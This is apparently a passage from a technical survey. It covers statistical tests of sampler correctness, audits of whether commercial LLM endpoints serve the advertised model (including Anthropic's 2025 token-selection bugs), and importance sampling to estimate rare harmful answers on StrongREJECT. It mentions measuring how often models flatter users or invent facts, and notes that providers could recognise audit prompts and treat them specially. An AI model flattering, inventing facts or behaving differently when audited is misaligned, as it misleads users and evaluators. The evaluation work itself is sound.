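Like SBC, the classifier test averages over all the datasets that the prior can generate, but an evaluator usually cares about only one of them. A sampler may fail only on that dataset, or only on datasets unlike it.

Posterior SBC, the variant that draws its true values from the posterior given the real data, addresses this problem. It relies on Bayesian updating working in stages, with the posterior from the first batch of data serving as the prior for the second. In *Posterior SBC*, Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues (2025) tried it on a model with 50 groups of five observations, written in two mathematically equivalent forms. The centred form samples each group's mean directly, while the non-centred form samples how far each group deviates from the overall mean, in units of the between-group spread.

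Ordinary SBC with 500 replicates found nothing wrong with the centred or the non-centred form. Posterior SBC, also with 500 replicates, found a problem with a different form on each of two datasets. When the groups differed widely and the noise was small, the non-centred form failed and the centred form passed. When the groups barely differed and the noise was large, the non-centred form passed, but the centred form failed and tended to overestimate the spread. Both datasets came from parameter values near the edges of the prior, so ordinary SBC had rarely tested similar ones. Stan reported possible bias in 12% of the centred form's fits during ordinary SBC, which could have alerted a careful user. Such warnings don't give the direction or size of the error, and many newer methods don't produce them.

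Ordinary SBC can also signal a problem that disappears when the test is conditioned on the observed data. Säilynoja and colleagues found this with a model of hare and lynx populations when they conditioned on historical pelt counts. The prior had been generating implausible populations that were hard to fit. Posterior SBC, the conditioned test, was faster because it avoided them, taking 2.5 hours for 500 replicates, while ordinary SBC took 6.5 hours for 250.

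One objection to posterior SBC is that its "true" values come from the sampler under test. Säilynoja and colleagues reply that a biased sampler is very unlikely to be biased consistently, so its first posterior will disagree with the one it gives after more data. This is plausible for most faults, but not for a sampler that ignores the data, which returns the prior both times and so passes on every parameter. Posterior SBC therefore needs the likelihood as a test quantity, as ordinary SBC does, and Säilynoja and colleagues include it.

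*GenSBI* (2026), a software package for fitting models by simulation, complements SBC with LC2ST, a classifier-based test that examines the posterior at a particular observation.

### Wrong models and small errors

Posterior SBC uses the real data but still simulates new data from the model, so a model that is wrong about the world can pass. Suppose an evaluator samples 20 answers to each of 50 paraphrases of a request and assumes that all the paraphrases have the same query risk. If the risks actually differ, the sampler can be perfectly calibrated for the evaluator's model while the interval is far too narrow. A posterior predictive check can reveal this by comparing the real data with new data simulated from the fitted model. In this example, the real counts would vary more between paraphrases than the simulated ones. Säilynoja and colleagues point out that the check tends to be lenient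 because it uses the same data to fit and judge the model.

Every version of SBC has trouble detecting small errors. Suppose a sampler's 90% intervals contain the true value only 87% of the time. With 100 replicates, the standard error of the measured coverage is about 3 percentage points, so the shortfall could easily be chance. With 1,000 replicates, the standard error is about 1 point, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Extra test quantities help only a little, because when the posterior is nearly right, most quantities computed from it are nearly right too.

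### Exact tests for Markov chain code

SBC requires thinning MCMC output, and correct code can fail the test if the tester thins too little. This can happen when the chain moves slowly, because a short run can make it look more efficient than it is.

Gandy and Scott (2020), in *Unit Testing for MCMC and other Monte Carlo Methods*, avoid thinning by starting the chain at the true value. That value is already an exact draw from the posterior, and correct code turns an exact draw into another exact draw, however slowly the chain moves. They derive two tests from this:

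- The two-sample test runs the chain for a few steps from each true value, then compares the resulting pairs of parameters and data with fresh pairs simulated from the model. Unlike Geweke's test, it draws new data for every run, so the pairs are independent.
- The rank test puts the true value at a random position in a short chain and fills in the rest by running the code in both directions from there. The rank of the true value among all the states is then exactly uniform. This requires a reversible chain, meaning one that looks the same forwards and backwards once it has reached its target distribution.

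Gandy and Scott compared these exact tests with older ones on a deliberately slow chain, using similar amounts of computing for each method. The exact tests rejected correct code about 1% of the time, as intended. Geweke's test rejected it in about half of the runs, and SBC rejected correct code in every run of a second experiment. More computing would have helped both older methods.

Gandy and Scott also planted an error that made the sampler draw from only half of each conditional distribution, choosing the left or right half at random. The two-sample test couldn't detect this, because the errors cancelled in the joint distribution of parameters and data. The rank test detected it every time when it ranked the product of the two parameters, but never did better than chance when it ranked the likelihood. When they planted a wrong variance, the two-sample test detected it only when it used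 the likelihood.

The tests can also find errors in published work. A signal-processing sampler from 1999 estimates how many sine waves a noisy recording contains. Its formula for accepting an additional wave left out a factor, which biased the sampler towards too few waves. At least nine later papers relied on the same formula. Other researchers proved in 2013 that the formula was wrong. Gandy and Scott showed that 1,000 replicates would have exposed the error, with p-values of about 10⁻⁶ from the two-sample test and 10⁻¹⁷³ from the rank test.

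Programmers rerun such tests whenever the code changes, so false alarms have to be very rare. Gandy and Scott's software repeats a test with more simulations only when the p-value is suspiciously low. This keeps the false alarm rate below 1 in 100,000 and adds about 70% to the average computation needed to test correct code.

Both tests check whether the chain preserves its target distribution, but not whether it converges to it. A chain that never moves would pass both tests because it preserves every distribution. The rank test can also reject correct code that isn't reversible. When the sampler updated its parameters in a fixed order, the test rejected it in 77% of runs.

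Tjelmeland and Kvaløy (2025), in *An MCMC hypothesis test to check a claimed sampler*, apply a similar idea to algorithms that are supposed to produce exact, independent draws. They take a draw from the algorithm and run a reversible chain from it for a fixed number of steps. If the algorithm is correct, the first and last states are interchangeable, so randomly swapping them in many such pairs shouldn't change the results systematically. They tested a 2013 algorithm for the G-Wishart distribution, which statisticians use to model networks of related variables. Several later methods depended on this algorithm because there was no alternative for general networks, but nobody had fully proved it correct. The test clearly showed that the algorithm samples from the wrong distribution. A sampler known to be exact for a restricted class of networks passed.

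For chains with a finite number of states, *Asymptotically Optimal Sequential Testing with Markovian Data* (2026) gives a test that needs no test quantity. The test monitors the transitions between states while the chain runs. It is certain to eventually stop a chain that has the wrong long-run distribution, and it limits the probability of ever stopping a correct one. For some simple programs, proof can replace testing. *Verifying Sampling Algorithms via Distributional Invariants* (2025) proves that one algorithm produces each whole number below n with equal probability.

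### Ranking things that are not numbers

Samplers that produce sequences, networks or ways of dividing items into groups may have too many possible outputs to compare their frequencies one by one. Saad, Freer and colleagues test such samplers with ranks in *A Family of Exact Goodness-of-Fit Tests for High-Dimensional Discrete Distributions* (2019). The tester chooses an ordering of all possible outputs, then finds the rank of each observed output among m fresh draws from the target distribution. The ranks are uniform for every m if and only if the sampler's distribution is the same as the target. The test requires only draws from the target, so it works even when the target's probabilities can't be computed.

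Discrete outputs often tie, so the tester has to break ties at random, as in SBC. Suppose 39 of 99 draws come before the observed output and the other 60 are identical to it. The rank should then be a random whole number from 39 to 99, with each equally likely. Flipping a separate coin for each tie would nearly always give a rank close to 69, so a correct sampler would fail. Saad and colleagues avoid this by attaching a random number to every output and comparing those numbers when outputs tie.

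The choice of ordering largely determines which faults the test can find. Saad and colleagues drew 256 strings of 16 bits (0.4% of the possible strings) from a source that favoured strings with an odd number of ones. Dictionary order spreads the favoured strings evenly among the rest, so it hardly helped the test detect the bias. The test detected it easily when all the strings with an even number of ones came first, but choosing that ordering required knowing which bias to look for.

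With the best possible ordering, the number of observations needed depends on the largest difference in probability for any single output, not on how many outputs are possible. For a largest difference of 0.1, a 5% false alarm rate and 97.5% power, the formula gives about 150,000 observations when m is 1. When every output is very improbable, as with long texts, the largest difference is tiny and the formula requires more observations than anyone could collect.

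The test is useful for deciding how long to run a chain. Saad and colleagues compared approximate samples of a 64 × 64 grid of magnetic spins with 650 exact ones. The approximate samples became hard to distinguish from the exact ones after 20,000 or 100,000 steps, depending on the temperature, whereas exact sampling took at least 500,000 steps. The comparison covered only energy, magnetisation and connected regions, the properties they had based the ordering on.

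### Bracketing a normalising constant

Sometimes the quantity of interest is p(y), the denominator in Bayes' formula. It is called a normalising constant because dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. Sampling can estimate it, but Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams (2015), in *Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo*, warn that very different algorithms can agree closely on a value that is far from the truth.

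Their method runs an estimator in two directions. The forward run starts from the prior and moves to the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions, collecting a weight at each step. The product of the weights is an unbiased estimate of p(y). Since it can't be negative, Markov's inequality limits how often it can be much too high:

P(estimate > a × p(y)) < 1/a

An estimate 100 times too high therefore occurs in fewer than one run in 100. No similar limit applies to estimates that are far too low, which occur when the run misses an important region of the posterior. The forward run thus gives a stochastic lower bound, an estimate unlikely to be far above the true value. The reverse run starts from an exact posterior draw and moves back to the prior. It gives an unbiased estimate of 1/p(y), whose inverse is a stochastic upper bound.

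When the two bounds differ by less than a factor of about 2.7, Grosse and colleagues treat the result as the true value. The remaining gap also limits how far, on average, the forward run's draws can be from the posterior. The tester already has an exact draw for simulated data, namely the parameters that generated the data, but usually has none for real data. *Measuring the reliability of MCMC inference with bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ancha and Roy, 2016) therefore added a procedure for checking whether results on simulated data are relevant to the real dataset.

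*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2024) adapts these bounds to language models. The target distribution is the model's distribution over answers, reweighted by a score for each whole answer. If the score is 1 for answers that a judge marks as harmful and 0 for the rest, the normalising constant is the query risk. The upper bound then requires one harmful answer drawn exactly from the target distribution. An evaluator can get one by sampling the model until it gives a harmful answer, but if the query risk is one in a billion, this takes a billion samples on average.

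| Test | What it needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| SBC on each parameter | A simulator and many refits | Ignored data, wrong correlations |
| SBC with the likelihood added | The likelihood function as well | Some errors in the prior, faults that cancel across datasets |
| Posterior SBC (Säilynoja and colleagues) | Real data, and refits that combine them with simulated data | Faults far from the observed data, a wrong model |
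| Classifier test (Yao and Domke) | Simulations and a good classifier | Patterns the classifier doesn't learn, faults at one dataset |
| Chain tests (Gandy and Scott) | Access to the chain's steps, and reversibility for the rank test | A chain that moves too slowly or not at all |
| Claimed-sampler test (Tjelmeland and Kvaløy) | A reversible chain with the right target | Errors that the chain doesn't correct in the steps allowed |
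| Discrete rank test (Saad and colleagues) | Draws from the target and an ordering | Differences that the ordering scatters evenly |
| Bidirectional Monte Carlo (Grosse and colleagues) | One exact draw from the posterior | Failures on real data that differ from the simulations |

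## Does a model endpoint sample from the distribution it is said to?

The tests described so far check code that a statistician can rerun at will, but evaluators of commercial AI models rarely have that access. They send prompts to an endpoint, the online service that returns a model's answers, and treat those answers as draws from the model named in their report. According to *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026), that name covers a model family, a version, a numerical precision, decoding and serving settings, and the rules of the interface. If the endpoint departs from any of these, the distribution of answers can change, and no single answer will show it.

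### Truncation, precision and hidden prompts

Suppose an endpoint applies top-p truncation at 0.9 and the report doesn't mention it. Any answer that contains an excluded token becomes impossible. The kept tokens have a total probability of at least 0.9, and the software divides each one's probability by that total, so each rises by a factor of at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Over 100 tokens these factors multiply, and an answer can become up to about 38,000 times as probable as it was without truncation. Most answers rise by far less, because where the model is confident the kept tokens already have nearly all the probability.

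The probabilities an endpoint returns with its text may not reflect the truncation. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists top-p as one reason reported log-probabilities may not describe the distribution the software sampled from.

Another common change is quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, for example 8 or 4 instead of 16, to save memory and money. Outside companies host many open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) because the largest are expensive to run. Wu and colleagues note that even the 8-bit version of one such model, Kimi K2, needs at least 16 GPUs in its official long-context set-up. Benchmarks are poor at revealing quantisation. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge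 test and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%.

Some endpoints also add text to the prompt. *AgentProv* (2026) compared the number of prompt tokens that nine endpoints reported with the number its auditors had sent. Five reported extra tokens, which suggests a hidden system prompt (standing instructions placed before the user's text). Even if the weights are as advertised, the evaluator is then sampling answers to a different prompt from the one they sent.

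### Arithmetic that depends on other people's requests

Even with the right weights and settings, the same request can produce different probabilities from one minute to the next. Computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 comes to 1,000 when added from left to right, because each 4 is rounded away. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,010.

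Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change how the GPU program splits up its sums, so a user's result can depend on how busy the server is. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) recounts that Horace He and the company Thinking Machines Lab traced most of the randomness in greedy decoding to this effect in 2025. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites their finding that 1,000 greedy runs of one prompt on a large Qwen model gave 80 different answers. A single greedy run is therefore one draw from a distribution, even when a report describes greedy decoding as deterministic.

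The differences can affect scores. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran the same models under different serving set-ups. For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on a set of competition maths problems, the standard deviation of accuracy was between 7 and 13 percentage points, depending on batch size. For an ordinary chat model of the same size, it was 2 points or less. The problem set is small, so each problem is worth about 3 points. Reasoning models also write long answers, in which an early difference can change much of the text that follows.

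He and Thinking Machines Lab also published a remedy, batch-invariant GPU programs. *CoRun* (2026) defines batch invariance as giving a request the same output regardless of which other requests are in its batch and its position among them. Serving frameworks have begun to offer such programs, but *LLM-42* (2026) found that they slow serving substantially, and suggests that this is why operators mostly keep deterministic inference for debugging and verification. Determinism also doesn't guarantee correctness, since a deterministic server with a bug will reproduce the same wrong distribution every time.

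At temperature 1, rounding noise is much smaller than the randomness of sampling, so it barely affects a simple count of harmful answers. It matters much more when an evaluator draws answers with one program and computes their probabilities with another, as some weighted estimators require. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (2025) explains that two such programs disagree on identical weights because they add numbers in different orders, store intermediate values at different precision, and round at different points.

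Suppose one engine's log-probabilities are consistently 0.01 higher per token than another's. Over a 500-token answer the gap adds up to 5, so the two engines' probabilities for that answer differ by a factor of e⁵, or about 150. If the per-token differences were instead independent, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.01, they would mostly cancel, and the typical factor would be only about 1.25. An evaluator therefore needs to know whether the differences consistently favor one engine, as well as how large they are.

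Researchers who train models by reinforcement learning have studied these gaps closely because they usually generate answers with one engine and update the model with another. *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) found positions where two engines running the same Qwen3-8B weights disagreed about which token was most probable. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the gaps are heavy-tailed, with a few tokens having very large ones, in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks.

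Two engines that run batch-invariant programs can still disagree with each other, even though each is consistent with itself. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025), batch-invariant programs only slightly reduced the gap between two engines, while installing the same GPU programs in both removed it completely.

### Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025

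The best-documented case of an endpoint sampling incorrectly involves Anthropic's Claude models. In August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. Anthropic closed the incident in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), on 17 September with a link to a technical postmortem. InfoQ (2025) reported that the postmortem identified three separate bugs, none caused by heavy demand, in infrastructure, request routing and compilation (the step that translates a model's code for a particular chip).

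The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* gives the symptoms. Some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses more often than it should have. Karvonen and colleagues, who include an Anthropic employee, describe the token-selection fault more exactly: it systematically prevented the most likely tokens from being sampled. (They also blame it for stray Thai and Chinese characters, which The Decoder lists as a separate fault.)

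The faults were temporary. In a blog post, Willison (2025) quotes an Anthropic notice that one bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September, with a growing impact from 29 August, and another affected Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from 26 August to 5 September. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, report that the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected peaked at 16%. Anyone who evaluated Sonnet 4 in those weeks was sampling from a mixture of working and faulty servers, in proportions that changed from day to day.

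A token-selection fault of this kind is especially damaging to estimates of rare harm. Suppose a model starts a harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000 and otherwise starts a refusal, and each kind of answer has only one possible first token. If a fault removes the most probable first token in 1% of requests, all of those requests will start a harmful answer. The measured rate will rise to about 1%, a hundred times the true rate. A real model can start a refusal in many ways, so the effect would be smaller, but the fault could still account for most of the measured rate.

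### Comparing two sets of answers

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of draws came from the same distribution. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies it to endpoints. The auditor draws one set of answers from a trusted reference and the other from the endpoint. For an open-weight model, the reference can be the published weights run on the auditor's own machine. For a closed model, it can be the same endpoint at an earlier date.

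Long answers almost never repeat word for word, so counting identical answers is hopeless with small samples. Gao and colleagues instead line up two answers to the same prompt and count the positions at which they have the same token. If A is the average of this count over pairs of answers, their statistic is

A(reference, reference) + A(endpoint, endpoint) − 2 × A(reference, endpoint)

For example, each answer might be a single token, "yes" or "no". If the reference gives "yes" 90% of the time and the endpoint 70%, two reference answers agree with probability 0.82, two endpoint answers with probability 0.58, and a mixed pair with probability 0.66. The statistic is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. It would average zero if the two distributions were identical. The statistic is an instance of the maximum mean discrepancy, a family of distances between distributions. To get a p-value, the auditor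 can shuffle the answers between the two sets many times, much as Yao and Domke shuffle labels.

Gao and colleagues tried the test on quantised and watermarked versions of five models. (A watermark is a slight bias in word choice that lets a provider recognise its own text.) They used 25 prompts, each with a snippet of Wikipedia to continue, and limited answers to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt from each source, the test detected the change with a median power of 77.4%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. It was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit arithmetic.

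They then audited 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 failed. An endpoint passed if it matched either the 32-bit or the 16-bit version, which is a lenient criterion. Every Perplexity endpoint failed, and one was about as far from the published weights of its Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no audited provider saw the results before publication.

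### Audits since 2024

Cai and colleagues tested the method on a provider that swaps the model only some of the time. When 20% of the answers came from an 8-bit version, the test flagged the endpoint hardly more often than one serving only the original model. The statistic is a squared distance, so replacing a fraction ε of the answers multiplies it by ε², which at 20% leaves 4% of its value under full replacement. A fault in 16% of requests, like Anthropic's at its peak, would be just as hard to find unless the faulty servers' answers were very different. For smaller models, Cai and colleagues found power below 20% even when every answer came from the 8-bit version, so Gao and colleagues' median doesn't apply to every case.

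Log-probabilities provide more information per request. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends the letter "x", asks for one token, and records the log-probabilities of the most likely candidates. These values vary between identical requests, so the test compares averages over repeated requests. It could detect a single step of further training. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly monitoring would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing.

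Over more than four months in 2025, the same team monitored 189 endpoints and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The team had no way to confirm the changes. Two providers declined to give details and two didn't reply. The method also needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a large gateway to such services, returned them. Cai and colleagues list Anthropic among the companies that did not offer log-probabilities in March 2025, so outsiders probably couldn't have used this method to catch the faults in Claude that summer.

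Chauvin and several of the same colleagues removed that requirement in 2026. They look for prompts on which two tokens are tied as the most probable first token, then sample at the lowest temperature available. A shift of 0.02 in the log-odds between the tied tokens changes a 50/50 split to 88/12 at temperature 0.01, but only to 50.5/49.5 at temperature 1. Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of these, the replacement of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a different 14-billion-parameter one.

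A failed test doesn't show why an endpoint differs from the reference model. In *AgentProv*, model equality testing rejected all five endpoints that seemed to have hidden prompts, but the results could not distinguish an added prompt from a substituted model. The distinction may matter little to an evaluator, since either one changes the target distribution, but it matters a great deal to anyone accusing a provider of fraud.

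Karvonen and colleagues describe an audit test by Zhu and colleagues (2025) that closely resembles SBC. It draws one answer per prompt from the endpoint and about 100 from a trusted copy, then ranks the endpoint's answer among the others using the copy's token probabilities. If the distributions match, the ranks are uniform. The test could not reliably detect 8-bit quantisation.

Karvonen and colleagues get a stronger check by fixing the seed from which the sampling software generates its random numbers. A verifier with the seed and the weights can then predict nearly every token. In their experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched the verifier's predictions when the provider had served the model correctly. The method detected 4-bit quantisation almost perfectly within 300 tokens. For a closed model, in practice only the developer can run this check, because it requires access to the weights.

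### Changes confined to rare outputs

All of these tests are most sensitive to what a model usually writes. Gao and colleagues' statistic is equivalent to squaring the difference between the two sources in each token's frequency at each position, then adding up the squares. Suppose a one-token harmful answer has a probability of one in a million under the reference and one in a thousand at the endpoint. The endpoint is a thousand times more likely to give that answer, but the statistic is only about 0.000002, which is 40,000 times smaller than in the yes/no example.

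A better statistical test wouldn't help much. In 250 answers to this prompt, the endpoint has a 22% chance of giving at least one harmful answer, and without one the auditor has no evidence of the change. No test with a 5% false alarm rate could therefore detect the change more than about 27% of the time. If the auditor used only Wikipedia prompts and the change affected only replies to harmful requests, even unlimited sampling would miss it.

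Some methods group rare outputs together by design. Wu and colleagues send the same request many times and compare the frequencies of the answers with the reference probabilities. They first merge every answer expected to appear less than once into a category called "other". With 100 requests, that category contains every answer with a probability below 1%, and the test can't detect changes in the mix of answers within it.

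Averaging over tokens can hide rare faults too. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a bug that made the sampler ignore the model's probabilities for 1% of tokens and pick at random from the two most likely candidates. This bug would affect about 63% of 100-token answers. In one mixture-of-experts model, their usual score, averaged over tokens, did not distinguish the bug from harmless hardware differences, but scores that gave more weight to rare, large deviations did.

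Changes to a model's weights are easier to catch than this arithmetic suggests, because they usually affect more than one kind of output. Gao and colleagues could detect fine-tuning on computer code from the model's continuations of Wikipedia, and the letter "x" was enough to reveal a single training step. Passing a test on ordinary prompts is therefore some evidence that the weights haven't changed. It is much weaker evidence that the provider isn't filtering certain requests, or recognising audit prompts and handling them with special care.

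An auditor can also compare the two query risks directly, because Gao and colleagues' method allows any feature of an answer, including a judge's verdict, to replace the token positions. The test then needs enough answers to include some harmful ones. If one answer in a thousand is harmful, that is about 3,000 answers to the prompt by the rule of three.

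## How does importance sampling estimate rare harmful outputs?

By the rule of three, an evaluator needs about three million answers to be 95% sure of seeing a harmful one when the query risk is one in a million. Importance sampling avoids most of that work by drawing answers from a second distribution, the proposal, which gives harmful answers far more often. The evaluator then corrects for the change by making each harmful answer count for less in the estimate.

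### The estimator

Let p(y) be the target's probability of giving answer y, and q(y) the proposal's. Let h(y) be 1 if the judge marks y as harmful and 0 otherwise. The evaluator draws answers y₁, …, yₙ from the proposal and computes

estimate = (1/n) × Σᵢ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

The ratio p(y)/q(y) is the importance weight. If the proposal gives a particular harmful answer 500 times as often as the target does, each occurrence counts as 1/500 of a harmful output.

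The estimate is unbiased if the proposal can produce every harmful answer that the target can, so that q(y) > 0 wherever h(y)p(y) > 0. This is the support condition. The proof takes two lines:

average of h(y)p(y)/q(y) under q = Σ q(y) × h(y)p(y)/q(y)

= Σ h(y)p(y) = query risk

If the proposal can't produce some of those answers, the first sum leaves them out, and the estimate is too low on average at any sample size.

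Suppose the target refuses with probability 0.999, gives harmful answer A with probability 0.0008 and gives harmful answer B with probability 0.0002. A proposal gives A with probability 0.4, B with probability 0.1 and a refusal otherwise. Both harmful answers then have a weight of 0.002. About half the draws are harmful, so the average weight, with refusals counted as zero, is about 0.001, the true query risk. With 100 draws, the standard error is 10% of the true value. Plain sampling would need about 100,000 draws to do as well.

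The evaluator has to compute each output's probability under both the target and the proposal, using the settings each one actually samples with. If top-p truncation removes a token from the proposal that the target can still use, the proposal may be unable to produce some harmful outputs that the target can, which violates the support condition. Numerical differences between serving engines also directly change the importance weights.

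In many other applications, statisticians know p only up to a constant factor. They then divide by the sum of the weights instead of by n, which keeps the estimate consistent but makes it biased. In the lecture slides *Monte Carlo*, Owen (2018) notes that this version is less suited to rare events, because even its best proposal puts half of the samples outside the event. Language models provide exact probabilities, so evaluators can use the unbiased version.

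### The ideal proposal

The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [Σ h(y)p(y)²/q(y) − (query risk)²]

The estimator's variance falls to zero when q(y) = h(y)p(y)/(query risk). This ideal proposal is the target distribution restricted to harmful answers and rescaled to sum to one. Every draw from it is harmful and has a weight equal to the query risk, so a single draw would give the exact query risk.

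The evaluator cannot simply apply the formula, because it contains the number they want to estimate. Sampling the target and keeping only the harmful answers produces draws from the ideal proposal, but it is as slow as plain sampling. The evaluator could also try to build the answer token by token, favouring each token according to the chance that an answer continuing from it will be harmful. Yang and colleagues point out that computing this chance means summing over every possible continuation. Before the first token, the chance equals the query risk, which is the number the evaluator is trying to estimate.

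Evaluators therefore look for a proposal that comes close. The survey *Optimality in importance sampling* (2025) lists two practical requirements for a proposal: the user must be able to draw samples from it and compute its probability at any point. An altered copy of the target model meets both requirements.

Yang and colleagues split the variance into two parts that show what makes a proposal good:

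variance = (query risk)²/n × [(1 − r)/r + D/r]

Here r is the share of the proposal's answers that are harmful, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how far the proposal's mix of harmful answers departs from the target's. In the example above, r is 0.5 and D is zero because the proposal, like the target, makes A four times as common as B. Suppose the proposal instead gives A with probability 0.49 and B with probability 0.01. Half the draws are still harmful, but D rises to 1.65 and the variance more than quadruples. This happens because the proposal under-covers B, giving it so rarely that its weight is ten times larger than before.

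Owen shows how easily a proposal can change too much. His example is a software project of ten tasks with random durations, which takes about 18 days on average, and the question is how likely it is to take more than 70. Owen first made every task four times as long on average. In 10,000 simulated projects, one then carried 43% of the total weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, the chain of tasks that determines the finish date, worked much better. With 200,000 simulations the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, with a standard error of about 1%, and the variance was about 1,200 times smaller than under plain sampling. (An earlier plain run of 10,000 projects had produced two late ones, which would suggest a probability six times too high.)

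### Mixing in the target

A standard safeguard is to draw some of the samples from the target. Hesterberg (1995) showed in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions* that this bounds the weights. If a fraction α of the samples come from the target, the mixture gives every answer a probability of at least α × p(y), so no weight can exceed 1/α. With α = 0.1, the variance can be at most about ten times that of plain sampling. Mixing in the target makes a very good proposal worse, however, because some of the samples will be ordinary refusals.

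### Altered copies of the target

Angell and colleagues (ICML 2026) apply importance sampling to harmful answers from language models. For each target model, they build a family of altered versions that refuse less often. They bring these versions closer to the target by mixing in its next-token probabilities at every step and by switching to the target after a set number of tokens.

Mixing at every token guarantees the support condition but not Hesterberg's bound. Each token can contribute a factor of up to 1/α to the weight, and these factors multiply. With α = 0.5, the weight of a 100-token answer could in theory reach 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Handing over to the target after five tokens would lower the limit to 32, because the remaining tokens would have the same probability in both distributions.

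Angell and colleagues use the cross-entropy method to search the family of versions for the one closest to the ideal proposal. They take 10% of the queries and draw answers from randomly chosen versions. They reweight the harmful answers to represent the target, then pick the settings that make those answers most probable. They use a single proposal for all the queries to each target model.

The method can only learn from the harmful answers that turn up in this first round. Owen gives an example of an event that can happen in two equally likely ways. The cross-entropy method settled on one of them and estimated about half the true probability.

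### Results on five models

The main test used the same five open models and 313 harmful StrongREJECT requests as the repeated-sampling experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The other three models in that experiment also answered far more requests harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples than under greedy decoding. The share of requests rose from 16.6% to 99.5% for Llama-3.2-1B, from 1.0% to 27.1% for Phi-4, and from 0.3% to 17.9% for Olmo-3-7B. The ranking of models also depended on the number of samples, with Llama-3.1-8B looking safer than Qwen2.5-7B until about 1,000 samples per request and less safe after that.

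Angell and colleagues drew 1,000 answers per request from the chosen proposal and compared the estimates with plain counts from 10,000 answers. Most of the estimates agreed closely with the counts. They report that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples for the same accuracy, and that 500 samples were enough for probabilities around 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a plain sample of 500 would contain no harmful answers 95% of the time. For every model, the proposal picked by the cross-entropy method had a lower error than the alternatives they tried.

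They also estimated how often Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B flatter the user or invent facts, using 20 harmless but leading questions for each trait. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size. Its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer trait.

Importance sampling saves samples rather than total computing, because the evaluator also has to compute each answer's probability under the target. It requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on a closed model.

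### How far down the reference reaches

The plain counts are a weak reference for the rarest harms. Their smallest nonzero value is one hit in 10,000, and the exact 95% interval for a single hit runs from about 0.025 to 5.6 in 10,000, a factor of more than 200. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that their reference is less reliable for queries where harmful outputs are this rare.

They also excluded every query whose reference count was zero. Judging by the repeated-sampling results, this removes about 26% of the queries for Llama-3.1-8B and 82% for Olmo-3-7B. The exclusion can distort the comparison among the queries that remain. A query with a true risk of 1 in 100,000 has about a 10% chance of producing at least one harmful output in 10,000 samples. If it does, it stays in the comparison with a reference value at least ten times too high, and an accurate importance-sampling estimate will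 look at least ten times too low.

Estimates below 1 in a million appear in the comparison as exactly 1 in a million. Every remaining reference is at least 1 in 10,000, so each of these estimates was more than 100 times below its reference, but the plot doesn't show how much further below it was.

The agreement is therefore good evidence for the method down to probabilities of about 1 in 10,000, but little evidence for it below that. Some published estimates are far smaller, such as 5 in a trillion for Phi-4 on one request. Harm may really be that rare for this request, or the proposal may have missed the harmful answers that Phi-4 is most likely to give. Checking the estimate to within 10% by plain sampling would take about 20 trillion answers.

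### A less favourable test

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) propose a rival method in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* and compare it with their own run of Angell and colleagues' method. They used Llama-3.1-8B, three categories of StrongREJECT requests and 1,024 samples per run. Averaged over five runs, the importance-sampling estimates for the three categories were off by 31%, 44% and 129%. Plain sampling with the same budget would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%.

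The proposals in these runs seem to have been poor. They gave harmful answers 2.3%, 1.9% and 0.4% of the time, while the target's own rates were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, respectively. A proposal is meant to produce harmful answers much more often than the target does, so the comparison is only weak evidence against a well-tuned version of the method. It still shows that someone else can apply the method and get worse estimates than by simply counting harmful answers.

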